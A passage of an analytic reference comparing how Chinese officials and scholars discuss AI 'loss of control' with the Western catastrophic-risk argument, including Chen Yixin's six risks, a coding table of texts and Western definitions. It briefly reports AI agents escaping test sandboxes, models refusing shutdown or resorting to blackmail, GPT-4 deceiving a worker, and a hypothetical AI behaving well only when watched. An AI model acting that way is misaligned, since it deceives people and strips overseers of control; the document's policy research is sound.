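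Wang used 失控 three times, all under this heading, where the term means something close to escape. The agents crossed limits their testers had set, and no attacker had told them to. Wang did not claim that they had aims of their own or that nobody could stop them, which a full escape would involve. But Wang presented loss of control as something that had begun to happen and that required "high vigilance" (高度警惕), whereas TC260, in its entries of 2024 and 2025, only declined to rule out a future danger.

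By contrast, the threat in Wang's account of OpenClaw comes from people. An attacker who takes over such an agent can use it to break into a network, attack other machines or steal information. Wang describes the agent as turning from a capable assistant into an undercover accomplice, but it is still acting for a person. Although Wang introduced the subject by talking about AI that acts autonomously, this is an operational failure caused by an attack.

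Wang did not name the companies or mention that a Chinese model had also escaped a British test environment in August. The complaint about false test reports could be a response to such findings or to American evaluations of Chinese models, but Wang named no report. Chinese viewers could easily have concluded that only foreign models get out of control.

The English version is weaker than the Chinese. Global Times shortened the heading to "model-control risks" in its summary of the list. Its fuller account mentions "the risk of advanced AI models losing control", but leaves out "extreme" and the call for high vigilance. An English reader might even think this means that the models lose control. The account also reports that the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but not that they attacked those systems, as the Chinese version does.

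### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared in China Cyberspace (中国网信), the CAC's magazine, under a title that means roughly "Build a solid AI security barrier and promote the healthy, orderly development of AI". The magazine posted it on WeChat on 13 September, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Etnet says it is also in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. That was presumably the August issue, since the eleventh issue's lead commentary went online in late November, so Chen probably finished writing before Wang spoke. He cannot have finished before July, because he gives figures for the end of June: more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and the models processed over 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day.

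The financial website 金融界 reprinted his list of risks in Chinese, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| Risk, in Chen's order | Who or what causes the harm | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts |
| 2. Cyberattack | Some states and organisations | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage |
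| 3. Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users | AI web crawlers, sensitive data entered into foreign products |
| 4. Technological monopoly | "Relevant countries", evidently led by the United States | Blacklists of companies, technology controls, closed-source products |
| 5. Social governance | AI in ordinary use, and laws that lag behind it | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, nobody clearly responsible for automatic decisions |
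| 6. Warfare | Whichever army has the better algorithms | The conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

This passage contains neither the term 失控 (loss of control) nor any demand for human control of AI. Both are also absent from Chen's opening paragraph, which Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) prints in Chinese. That paragraph quotes Xi saying that China must firmly hold the initiative (主动权) in developing and governing AI. The Chinese press accounts of Chen's remedies report neither phrase. He may still have used one of them in passing, because Lianhe Zaobao mentions that he reviewed Xi's statements on governing AI, and Xi's July speech contained both. Even if he did, loss of control would still not be one of his six risks.

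Two of the risks come close to loss of control over AI. In his account of cyberattacks, Chen describes a stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. His concern is that such attacks are cheap and need less skill, so more attackers can threaten Chinese infrastructure, rather than whether anyone can call the attacks off. Under social governance, he says that AI has outgrown the traditional framework for regulating technology and that laws and ethical rules often lag behind. A government that falls behind in this way has lost some control over how people use AI, though the AI itself may be doing what its owners want.

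Chen and Wang both mention the same kind of agent. The open-source tools that Chen calls 龙虾 ("lobster"), popular in the first half of 2026, almost certainly include OpenClaw. He complains that outsiders can remotely take over a user's device and that private information leaks. Wang agrees completely, and neither official describes an agent that acts against everyone's wishes.

Chen is less cautious about warfare than other parts of the government. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and he does not ask for human control of weapons. The danger he sees in this field is apparently that China could lose. Eleven days later, the Defence Ministry's spokesman did ask for human control. The same month, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to be careful with military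 AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times.

### His remedies

United Daily News's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), from Taiwan, gives Chen's remedies in order:

1. The Communist Party must lead in everything, including control of the internet and of data.
2. Government departments should work together and build AI security into their other security work.
3. A supervision platform should monitor AI risks and give early warning, and the authorities should regularly publish guidance on prevention.
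4. China should put more effort into innovation, which Lianhe Zaobao explains as research on chips, software and basic principles, along with faster construction of data and computing infrastructure.
5. The legal system needs strengthening.
6. The authorities should find new ways to inform and mobilise the public.
7. China should deepen international cooperation.

These follow Xi's four remedies quite closely. They include laws, monitoring and warnings, but none of the press accounts mentions emergency response. That omission fits Chen's list of risks, because an emergency plan is for when something has already gone wrong, and most of the dangers he lists come from people whom a security service would try to identify in advance.

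The supervision platform could help against an escape if it monitored what the most capable models did, such as attempts to leave a test environment, and not only political rumours and leaked data. Chen also wants officials to study the potential risks of new technologies, which could include escape but would not require them to look for it.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants specific laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI. This proposal is promising because a law on research and development could cover powerful models that exist only in a laboratory, which TC260's frameworks may miss. The idea has support elsewhere in the government, since Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

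English-language outlets reported the article differently. China Daily left out the Party's leadership and the names of the American models. Mint, an Indian newspaper, wrote that Chen had put political security at the centre "rather than focusing solely" on whether AI might escape human control, which suggests that escape was at least part of his subject. The Straits Times included his warning about American models in a story about how China is preparing for such an escape. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) is closer to the Chinese text, describing Chen as seeing the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

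### Why the lists differ

The two agencies have different jobs. Chen's ministry catches spies and protects the political system, and his first three risks are what an intelligence chief would be expected to say about almost any new technology. The ministry's WeChat warnings of 2025 had a similar emphasis. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a general article on national security that Chen wrote ten years after Xi introduced his security concept, praised new security laws and public education, and called for more technological self-reliance and better ways to answer foreign sanctions. All four concerns return in his AI article, as legislation, public mobilisation, research on chips, and opposition to technology controls. He seems to have applied his ministry's usual agenda to a new subject. Wang's bureau deals with cybersecurity, and an agent that breaks out of a sandbox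 to attack real computers is a cybersecurity incident whatever its motive.

This does not explain everything, because Chen discussed subjects well beyond his own ministry's work, including opaque algorithms, unclear legal responsibility and the future of warfare. He could have added a sentence on loss of control over AI, and he had Xi's speech as a precedent.

Timing probably accounts for part of the omission. If the article went to press in August, Chen may have written it before officials had time to consider the July incidents, while Wang had several more weeks. Bloomberg found no sign that the ministry had timed the article to answer the American companies calling for a slowdown, and an August text could hardly have answered proposals made in September. But Chen didn't need a recent incident to know about the general risk, because Framework 2.0 had made preventing loss of control a principle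 a year earlier, and the regulator that oversaw the framework also runs the magazine he was writing in.

The officials' different audiences explain less. Wang was speaking on television before a week of public cybersecurity education events, and a sandbox escape is a vivid story. Chen was writing in a magazine for people who work on internet policy, but those readers have more need than television viewers to know that a model might evade its tests, because some of them will write the rules. Wang's remarks were stronger in Chinese than in English, which also counts against the idea that Chinese officials talk about loss of control mainly to please foreigners.

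Chen and Wang may also judge the danger differently. Chen sees a powerful model as dangerous because of who has it. In this view, if Claude Mythos finds flaws in software, foreigners could use it against Chinese power stations, and one sensible answer is to build a Chinese model that finds the flaws first. Wang accepts this argument and adds that capable models may escape from the people testing them. China cannot solve that problem by catching up with foreign models, and doing so may make it worse.

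Suppose a Chinese laboratory's new model broke out of its sandbox and damaged a Chinese hospital's records, with no hostile force, foreign spy or careless user involved. The incident would plainly belong under the second challenge in Wang's list. In Chen's list, it would fit only under social governance, as a question of who was responsible for an automatic decision.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that each official wrote from the agency's usual concerns, and that loss of control had become a concern for the CAC but not yet for the security ministry. This does not amount to a quarrel between the two agencies. Chen did not deny that AI could escape, and the CAC published his article in its own magazine. Wang complained about export controls, as Chen did, so the regulator isn't arguing for slower Chinese progress either. Chen's omission still reflects his ministry's priorities.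 He left loss of control out of the six dangers he chose to present to the public, and his ministry has far more power to investigate and punish than TC260 does.

### The party press in November and December

Chinese official media continued to cite Xi's speech after September. The People's Daily column of 4 November on a "people's line of defence" for cybersecurity opens with his question about machines that think. On 1 December the newspaper published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), on building a "safe and controllable" system of AI development. The column quotes his proposal on awareness of risk and calls safety and controllability an increasingly important condition for AI's development. Both are columns rather than editorials, so they carry less authority than the speech.

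China Cyberspace's November commentary on online content, *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), stays closer to Chen's concerns. It describes AI as both a new tool for governing the internet and a new test of that governance. The dangers it lists are covert mobilisation, precisely targeted infiltration and messages that spread like a chain reaction, all of which involve people trying to influence other people.

Neither of the two People's Daily headlines uses 失控 (loss of control), although Xi had used it in the same speech. 可控 (controllable) is the safer choice for a headline because it states a goal and doesn't imply that anyone has lost control.

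## How often Chinese security texts discuss loss of control

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often Chinese security writers discuss losing control of AI. Researchers have counted technical papers on AI safety, keywords in Chinese journals, and the countries that military articles mention, but none of these counts can be used to estimate how common 失控 ("loss of control") is in security journals.

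### What researchers have counted

Chinese scholars often survey a field with CiteSpace, a program that maps the keywords of many articles and groups those that appear together. *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* covers research on the ethical risks of AI from 2014 to 2024, and finds that Chinese authors focused on education, ethical risk and ethical governance. *人工智能与公共治理* covers about ten years of articles on AI and government, and mentions risk only in general terms. *中国国家安全研究进展与展望* (2023) covers national security research from 2001 to 2021, and describes a field scattered over many subjects. None of the three abstracts mentions loss of control over AI, so it was probably not a leading theme in any of these fields, but the abstracts could easily have left out a smaller theme.

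Keywords are a poor way to find articles that discuss loss of control (失控). Qi Haotian's 2025 article on cooperation and rivalry over AI uses 失控 five times, but its keywords are terms such as "competition and cooperation", "risk theory" and "risk level". A keyword map would therefore show that the article is about risk but miss its discussion of loss of control.

Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Some of the papers tested whether language models seek power or are aware of themselves, which are two of the steps in TC260's account of an escape. But computer scientists write such papers, so the count doesn't show how many security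 scholars share their concern.

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the Chinese debate on military AI using official, military and academic sources. It identifies three principles, one of which is "the primacy of Party-led human control". This finding identifies a theme but not how often it appears, and the principle is as much about which people are in control as about whether people are in control.

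### The Lancaster study of 140 military articles

The largest published word count of Chinese writing on military AI is in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a Lancaster University study published in the journal International Affairs. It covers every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in its title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. The study combined a reading of each article with a word count by Weiciyun, a Chinese text-analysis program.

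The study was about the United States, which 90 of the 140 articles mention. The articles also mention it more often than all other foreign countries combined. The study does not report what share of the articles raise safety, reliability or control, so it does not show how common those worries are.

It judges that caution about military AI is "rarely reflected" in the articles, which overwhelmingly urge China to act quickly. The main example of caution is an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warn that basing reforms on a vague understanding of AI could harm the modernisation of the armed forces and cause inefficiency, confusion and disorder. They worry that AI will fall short of the army's expectations, not that the army will lose control of it.

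This seems to conflict with Bresnick's finding that almost every article he reviewed on escalation expected AI to make escalation harder to control. Much of the difference comes from how the articles were selected. Bresnick's search terms favoured worried authors, while the Lancaster search included general articles on military uses of AI. The Lancaster search would also have missed Huang Zhong's 2020 article on intelligent weapons and the struggle for power, because its title contains 智能 ("intelligent") but not 军事 ("military"). The findings can also both be true, because a writer can list the dangers of military AI and still want China to hurry.

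In Bresnick's CSET sample, 45 per cent of the articles discussed obstacles to military AI, but these obstacles include missing data and expensive tests, so the figure doesn't show how many articles discussed loss of control either. Both samples are small compared with the thousands of commentaries, reports and articles that Bresnick notes Chinese strategists and defence academics have published.

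### Twenty texts compared

The table below covers twenty of the Chinese texts discussed in this reference. "Named" means the text mentions loss of control in a list or a phrase without explaining it. "Argued" means at least a passage discusses how it might happen or what to do about it, and "central" means it is a main subject. Texts are coded by meaning, so Su and Jia count as discussing uncontrolled spread even though they never write 失控. The last column uses the same scale to rate discussion of escape alone.

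| Text | Loss of control in any sense | Main sense | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official texts** | | | |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Named | Not specified | Unclear |
| TC260 framework 1.0, 2024 | Argued | Operational failure, spread, escape | Named |
| TC260 Framework 2.0, 2025 | Argued | Spread, escape | Argued |
| Defence Ministry answer, March 2026 | Named | Escalation | Named |
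| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Argued | Operational failure | Absent |
| Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Named | Not specified | Unclear |
| Wang Lihong's five challenges, September 2026 | Argued | Operational failure, escape | Argued |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | Absent | None | Absent |
| TC260 Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Argued | Operational failure, escape | Argued |
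| **Scholars and experts** | | | |
| Wang Yanyu, 2020 | Argued | Operational failure, escape | Argued |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Central | Operational failure, escape | Central |
| Huang and Yao, 2023 | Absent | None | Absent |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | Argued | Escalation | Named |
| Yang and Chen, 2024 | Argued | Operational failure | Absent |
| Su and Jia, 2025 | Argued | Spread | Absent |
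| Qi, 2025 | Argued | Escalation | Named |
| Weng, 2025 | Central | Escape | Central |
| Li Qiang's glossary entry, 2025 | Central | Operational failure, spread, escape | Argued |
| Tsinghua CISS report on misuse, 2026 | Argued | Spread | Absent |
| Zhang Xin, Global Times | Named | Unclear | Unclear |

Eighteen of the twenty texts raise loss of control in some sense, but only seven argue about escape or make it central. Another four only mention escape, six leave it out, and three are too vague to classify.

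The table includes these texts because they discuss the dangers of AI, and some, such as Li's entry, because loss of control is their subject. Seven in twenty is therefore not an estimate of how often Chinese security writers discuss escape, and the true proportion is probably much lower. The table also leaves out the PLA articles that Bresnick read, because his summaries mostly combine several authors and individual articles can't be coded from them.

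All three official texts in the table that argue about escape come from the internet regulator or the standards committee under it. The four scholarly texts that do so are by a historian of science, a group of computer scientists, a doctoral student at the Central Party School and a military lawyer. The specialists in international relations write about escalation or spread, and mention escape in passing or not at all.

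Some of the codes are debatable. Chen warns that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, which a generous reader could count as uncontrolled spread. But the long passages of his article quoted in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* describe hostile users and foreign products, not AI that resists control, so "absent" seems fairer. A strict reader could also recode Wang Lihong's agents from "escape" to "operational failure", because they broke out of their test environments but nobody reported that they could not be stopped.

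### What distorts a count

A search for 失控 ("loss of control") finds several different worries. At the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control while machines were still rudimentary. His remark, quoted in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, was about unreliable neural networks, but a word count would group it with Weng's worry about superintelligence.

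The same search can also miss the most relevant passage in a text. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety by the industry ministry's research institute, puts 技术失控 ("technology out of control") at the end of a short list in its opening pages. Its main discussion comes later, under 行为不可控 ("uncontrollable behaviour"). CAICT explains that large models develop abilities that nobody can predict from theory or precisely limit through training. It cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and others in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail when faced with being switched off.

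The word 可控 ("controllable") causes the opposite problem, because officials use it by habit. 央广网's summary of Framework 3.0 uses the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" but never 失控 ("loss of control"), although the framework itself keeps the principle of preventing loss of control. Foreign readers sometimes give the formula more meaning than it has. Issue 20 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, took the formula's appearance in a 2025 essay by Chen, apparently the Minister of State Security, as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. But Chen's article of September 2026 listed six risks and did not include loss of control, so he was probably just repeating the slogan in 2025.

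The Foreign Ministry's spokesman spoke of AI "getting out of control" in his answer of 15 September 2026 and used the set formula a few sentences later, according to ETV Bharat. A count of both terms would record two mentions, but only the first is much evidence of concern.

Reprints inflate the totals further. The CAC's WeChat account published a three-paragraph notice on Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网, Xinhua's website, reprinted it that evening, and by the next day the same text was on the website of the party journal Qiushi and, through Beijing News, on the capital's news site 千龙网. A database would show four articles, though a single office wrote the text. The notice also takes its guiding principle, on risk awareness and controllability, from Xi's speech in July, so counting every repetition would measure how well the propaganda system distributes a phrase.

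Access to the texts is also limited. CNKI charges for most full articles, and in 2023 it suspended many foreign universities' access to several of its collections, including dissertations. Researchers outside China may therefore see only an abstract, which can omit a discussion of loss of control that appears in the full text. The Lancaster study used only openly accessible articles, not internal military documents, in which officers might write more frankly about weapons they cannot control.

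Readers who don't know Chinese depend on translators, who choose texts that interest them or their audience. Subscribers to the newsletter ChinAI voted for CAICT's safety evaluations as the next text to translate (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). The writer who quoted Zhang Bo deliberately chose three of the scientists most vocal on safety. AGORA marks the 2024 framework as especially important or interesting but does not track TC260 by name, so it is little help in comparing the committee's publications over time (AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*). All of this probably makes loss of control look more common to English readers than it is in Chinese texts.

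Summaries can also put loss of control in the wrong category. Geopolitechs describes the 2024 framework as having three types of risk, with an AI beyond human control among the "derivative" ones. TC260 added the derivative type only in 2025 and had previously listed the danger under ethics. Anyone using that summary to compare the two versions would miss the move.

### Mentions since 2024

Official mentions of loss of control have grown since 2024. The best evidence comes from bodies that revised their own documents, since the author and purpose stayed the same. TC260 included one sentence on an uncontrollable AI in 2024, added a guiding principle in 2025, and described real cases of deception and refused shutdown in 2026. CAICT launched a benchmark for AI models in 2024 that covered content, resistance to attack, and applications. The second version, released on 10 February 2026, added "frontier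 safety", which includes self-awareness, deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Developers can ignore a principle more easily than a test they have to pass, although CAICT's benchmark is not a legal requirement.

More senior people have also taken up the subject. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that China had been talking more concretely about catastrophic risks since the start of that year. In July Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that an AI that repeatedly improved itself could escape control (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang (not the military lawyer of the same name) told a conference in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. The quotation is from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of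 AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), so his exact words need checking against the Chinese. A few weeks after the conference, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control.

More mentions do not necessarily mean a higher priority. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the conference where Xi spoke, concludes that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and political content, and that proposals built around loss-of-control scenarios are unlikely to win their support. CAICT's 2026 report says attention worldwide is moving from large-scale risks to the practical ones that hold back industry. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260's research report on agents is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, with some measures for limiting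 an agent's autonomy.

There is no good evidence that loss of control takes up a growing share of Chinese scholars' writing on AI. Liu Yuqing and colleagues made escape a main subject in 2021, and Huang Tiejun, one of the seven, had written in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, leaving open whether people would meet "angels or devils". Raw mentions have very likely risen since then, because Chinese scholars publish far more about AI than they used to. The CiteSpace study of AI ethics found slow growth in the literature followed by a rapid increase, and the Lancaster study found little interest in military AI before 2015. If every topic in a growing field receives more articles, more mentions of 失控 would not by themselves show that scholars are giving the topic more attention. Measuring this would require counting mentions in the same journals each year, checking what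 the term means in each passage, and dividing by the number of articles on AI.

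## The Chinese passages compared with the Western catastrophic-risk argument

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. It would do these things because they would help it win at chess. The AI in TC260's 2024 framework also copies itself and gathers resources, but TC260 gives no reason why it would.

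### The Western argument in five steps

A few writers in English developed most of the argument. Besides Omohundro, they include the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Superintelligence*, 2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Human Compatible*, 2019), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021). Their versions differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps. Suppose, for example, that a pension fund puts a very capable AI in charge of its investments and tells it to raise the returns the fund reports.

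1. Someone builds a capable planner. Carlsmith has in mind a system that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, makes plans and carries them out, and understands what gaining power over people would do for those plans. The fund wants such a system because it makes money.
2. The system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The fund wanted good pensions but asked for high reported returns, which the AI can also achieve by overvaluing assets. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Bostrom adds that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
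3. Those goals give the system reasons to gain resources and resist correction. Money, computers and influence help with nearly every goal, and an AI that someone has switched off or reprogrammed will not reach the goal it has now. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. The robot needs no fear of death to see this.
4. Oversight fails. The fund's AI may work out that honest reports would lead the managers to change its target, and so behave well whenever auditors are watching.
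5. People lose power permanently. One very powerful system, or many that people depend on, could leave them unable to take control back.

Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. For instance, he put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones at 40 per cent. He multiplied all six to get about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10 per cent. The figures are one person's guesses, but a critic can see which of them to dispute.

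None of the steps requires an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Russell thinks films about machines that become conscious and turn on people miss the point, because the danger is a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal.

"Western" is a loose label for this argument, since three Tsinghua University professors co-wrote the 2024 Science paper that contains a version of it.

### How Western sources define loss of control

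In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, defined loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition alongside competing ones. The 2026 edition of the report keeps both conditions and lists loss of control under malfunctions, one of its three categories of AI risk, with malicious use and systemic risks. The report's definition is much narrower than the one Li Qiang wrote for Tsinghua's glossary, under which a translation program that garbles a contract is already out of control.

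The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI resembles TC260's wording more closely. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It lists self-replication, power-seeking behaviour and "self-reasoning" among the possible sources, which resemble three of TC260's five clauses. But the European list begins with misalignment with human intent or values and also includes deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, none of which appear in TC260's 2024 entry.

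Western writers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI undermines human control, as in the five steps above. In the passive kind, people stop meaningfully overseeing the AI for reasons of their own. Trustees who approve the pension fund's reports unread have lost control even if the AI is honest. TC260's principle that humans should keep the final decision works better against the passive kind, because it requires someone to review what the AI produces.

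Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found so many definitions that it looked at scenarios instead. It reviewed 130 works, extracted twelve scenarios, and compared them by how much harm they would do and how hard that harm would be to stop. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage at which American agencies begin to treat an event as a national one.
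- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which the organisation's summary equates with human extinction.

Most Chinese passages about operational failure describe deviations, while Framework 2.0's principle on human survival points to the strict degree of loss of control. Carlsmith's outcome fits the scheme badly, because people could survive for centuries without any power over their future. Their loss of power would be permanent, and so not bounded, but it would not be extinction.

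Apollo Research accepts ordinary malfunctions as triggers, as well as AI with the wrong goals. A faulty warning system that helped to start a nuclear war could therefore count as loss of control, so the definition covers some of the fears of Chinese defence writers. It would leave out the case that worries them as much, in which the software on both sides works properly and the war still escalates.

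The organisation's remedies are closer to TC260's than its definitions are. It does not think measurements of what a model can do are good enough yet to base regulation on, so it recommends limiting where people use an AI, which tools it has, and what it may do without asking. Framework 3.0's rule that an agent should get only the permissions it needs is the same idea.

### Western critics

Many Western specialists reject the argument or think it can wait. The Brookings Institution commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) challenges it on practical and philosophical grounds. Its practical case is that AI companies are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity, and that governments should spend their limited resources on more urgent harms. It cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely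 or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also cites a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that worrying about such risks is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Russell replies to the Mars comparison that people are already planning the move, and that nobody has asked what they will breathe when they arrive. The evidence on timing has also weakened. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that large language models showed no sign of their earlier rapid improvement. By April 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists was warning that the best systems finished in hours coding work that took expert teams weeks. Their statement appears in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The survey result could still be right, since companies may reach general intelligence by other methods or not at all, but a system can be dangerous at hacking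 without being generally intelligent.

The philosophical case is that AI systems are tools that do nothing until a person tells them to, and that their apparent purposes are an illusion because developers put them there. Xi Jinping's phrase "trusted tool" and much Chinese writing on AI and security rest on the same idea.

The commentary describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a check meant to keep out machines. The model pretended to have poor eyesight so that the worker would agree, though nobody had told it to lie. The commentary therefore accepts that a tool with a badly chosen task can deceive people, and that a far more capable one could be extremely risky. It disagrees with Bostrom mostly about when this will matter.

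The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom the commentary also cites, has a different objection. She holds that general intelligence requires sentience, and that nothing in a language model could feel pain or hope. If she is right, the danger may be remote. But the pension fund's AI would only need to predict what its managers would do, which does not obviously require feeling.

### The framework's chain beside these steps

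TC260's entry includes the middle steps of the Western argument but not its beginning or end. Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any capable planner to acquire resources and seek power. Self-replication is also a middle step, because a system that has copied itself elsewhere is harder to switch off. In the Western account, an AI does these things to achieve some other goal, but TC260 lists them side by side, so a reader cannot tell whether the AI copies itself to survive, to gain power or for no reason.

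The Western argument starts with a mistaken goal, while TC260's account starts with only fast technical progress or, in 2025, a sudden leap in intelligence. This difference affects what a regulator would do. If mistaken goals are the cause, engineers can study how training produces them and look for signs that a model is hiding its aims. If rapid progress is the cause, the obvious responses are to slow down, which China has not proposed, or to add emergency stops, which may not work. Elsewhere, TC260 asks developers for value alignment, but it does not connect this with its account of how control might fail.

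In TC260's framework, AI contends with people for control, but TC260 does not describe who wins or whether the loser could recover. Western writers treat the permanence of the loss as the main reason to worry in advance, since people can learn from a disaster only if they are still in charge afterwards. TC260's later references to human survival come closer to this concern.

Chinese authors knew about mistaken goals before TC260 wrote its entry. Liu Yuqing and colleagues had taken an example from Bostrom, and Wang Yanyu had described systems that depart from their original goals. The omission therefore reflects the drafters' priorities or shortage of space more than a gap in Chinese specialists' understanding.

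### Whether 自我意识 means consciousness

TC260 adds one link, 自我意识, that the Western argument does without. The term can mean self-consciousness in the philosophical sense or, more loosely, a system's awareness of itself. Engineers writing in English use "situational awareness" for something close to the looser sense, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running, and whether somebody is testing it. Carlsmith requires a similar kind of awareness in the first step of his argument.

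Chinese scientists sometimes seem to use words for consciousness to mean things such as situational awareness and long-term goals. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that "consciousness" in one passage of Liu and colleagues' paper seems to mean whatever lets people learn quickly from a few examples, and in another seems to mean situational awareness or "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims. It also says that Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University probably meant long-term goals, situational awareness and strategic planning when he warned of machines with 主观意识 ("subjective consciousness").

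CAICT's 2026 benchmark also supports the loose reading, because it tests for self-awareness and nobody knows how to test for inner experience.

However, Zhang Bo has also speculated that a language model would need 自我意识 to align with people completely, which he considered unnecessary. He can hardly have meant scheming by the term there. By contrast, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai by Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues, explicitly describes a superintelligence as having first-person experience (第一人称体验) and self-awareness (自我觉知), and as knowing how to preserve itself.

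The order of TC260's clauses also counts against reading 自我意识 (self-awareness) loosely, as situational awareness. A system would need to understand its situation before it planned to acquire resources or copy itself, so situational awareness should come first, as it does for Carlsmith. TC260 puts self-awareness third, just before seeking power, as if the system became conscious and then began to want power. But the list may be unordered, and a committee with members from many fields may never have settled what the word meant. Until it does, a regulator who takes the word literally could wait for a sign that no instrument can detect, while one who takes it loosely could start testing models now.

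### Cause, culprit, harm, remedy and likelihood

| | Cause | Who is to blame | Harm | Remedy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western argument | Goals the makers did not intend | Developers who cannot check those goals | Permanent loss of human power | Better goals, tests for hidden aims, slower development | Disputed (Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10%) |
| TC260 frameworks | Rapid progress or a sudden leap, then self-awareness | Nobody named | Contest for control, threat to human survival | Emergency stops, tests, limits on agents | "Cannot be ruled out" |
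| Weng | AI passes its safety threshold | Developers, and the AI itself | Collapse of values, science and social order | Physical cut-off, lifelong liability | Unknown, but plan as if certain |
| International relations scholars | Rivalry, easy spread, foreign control of AI | Foreign states and companies, misusers | Lost influence, misuse, conflict | Diplomacy, shared standards | Mostly present already |
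| Military writers | Speed, false alarms, bad data | The United States in official statements, either side in journals | A war nobody can stop | Human decisions, testing, backup systems | Higher in a crisis |
| Ministry of State Security (Chen Yixin) | Powerful AI in hostile or careless hands | Hostile forces, foreign spies, careless users | Political instability, leaks, damaged infrastructure | Party leadership, monitoring, laws, Chinese technology | Present already |

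The Chinese passages and the Western argument differ most over who is to blame. In the Western argument everyone may mean well, as in the example of the pension fund that wanted only to pay good pensions. Chen and the international relations scholars mostly look for an adversary. Mint drew a similar contrast in September 2026, writing that Beijing also asked who controls the technology and whether rivals could turn it against China.

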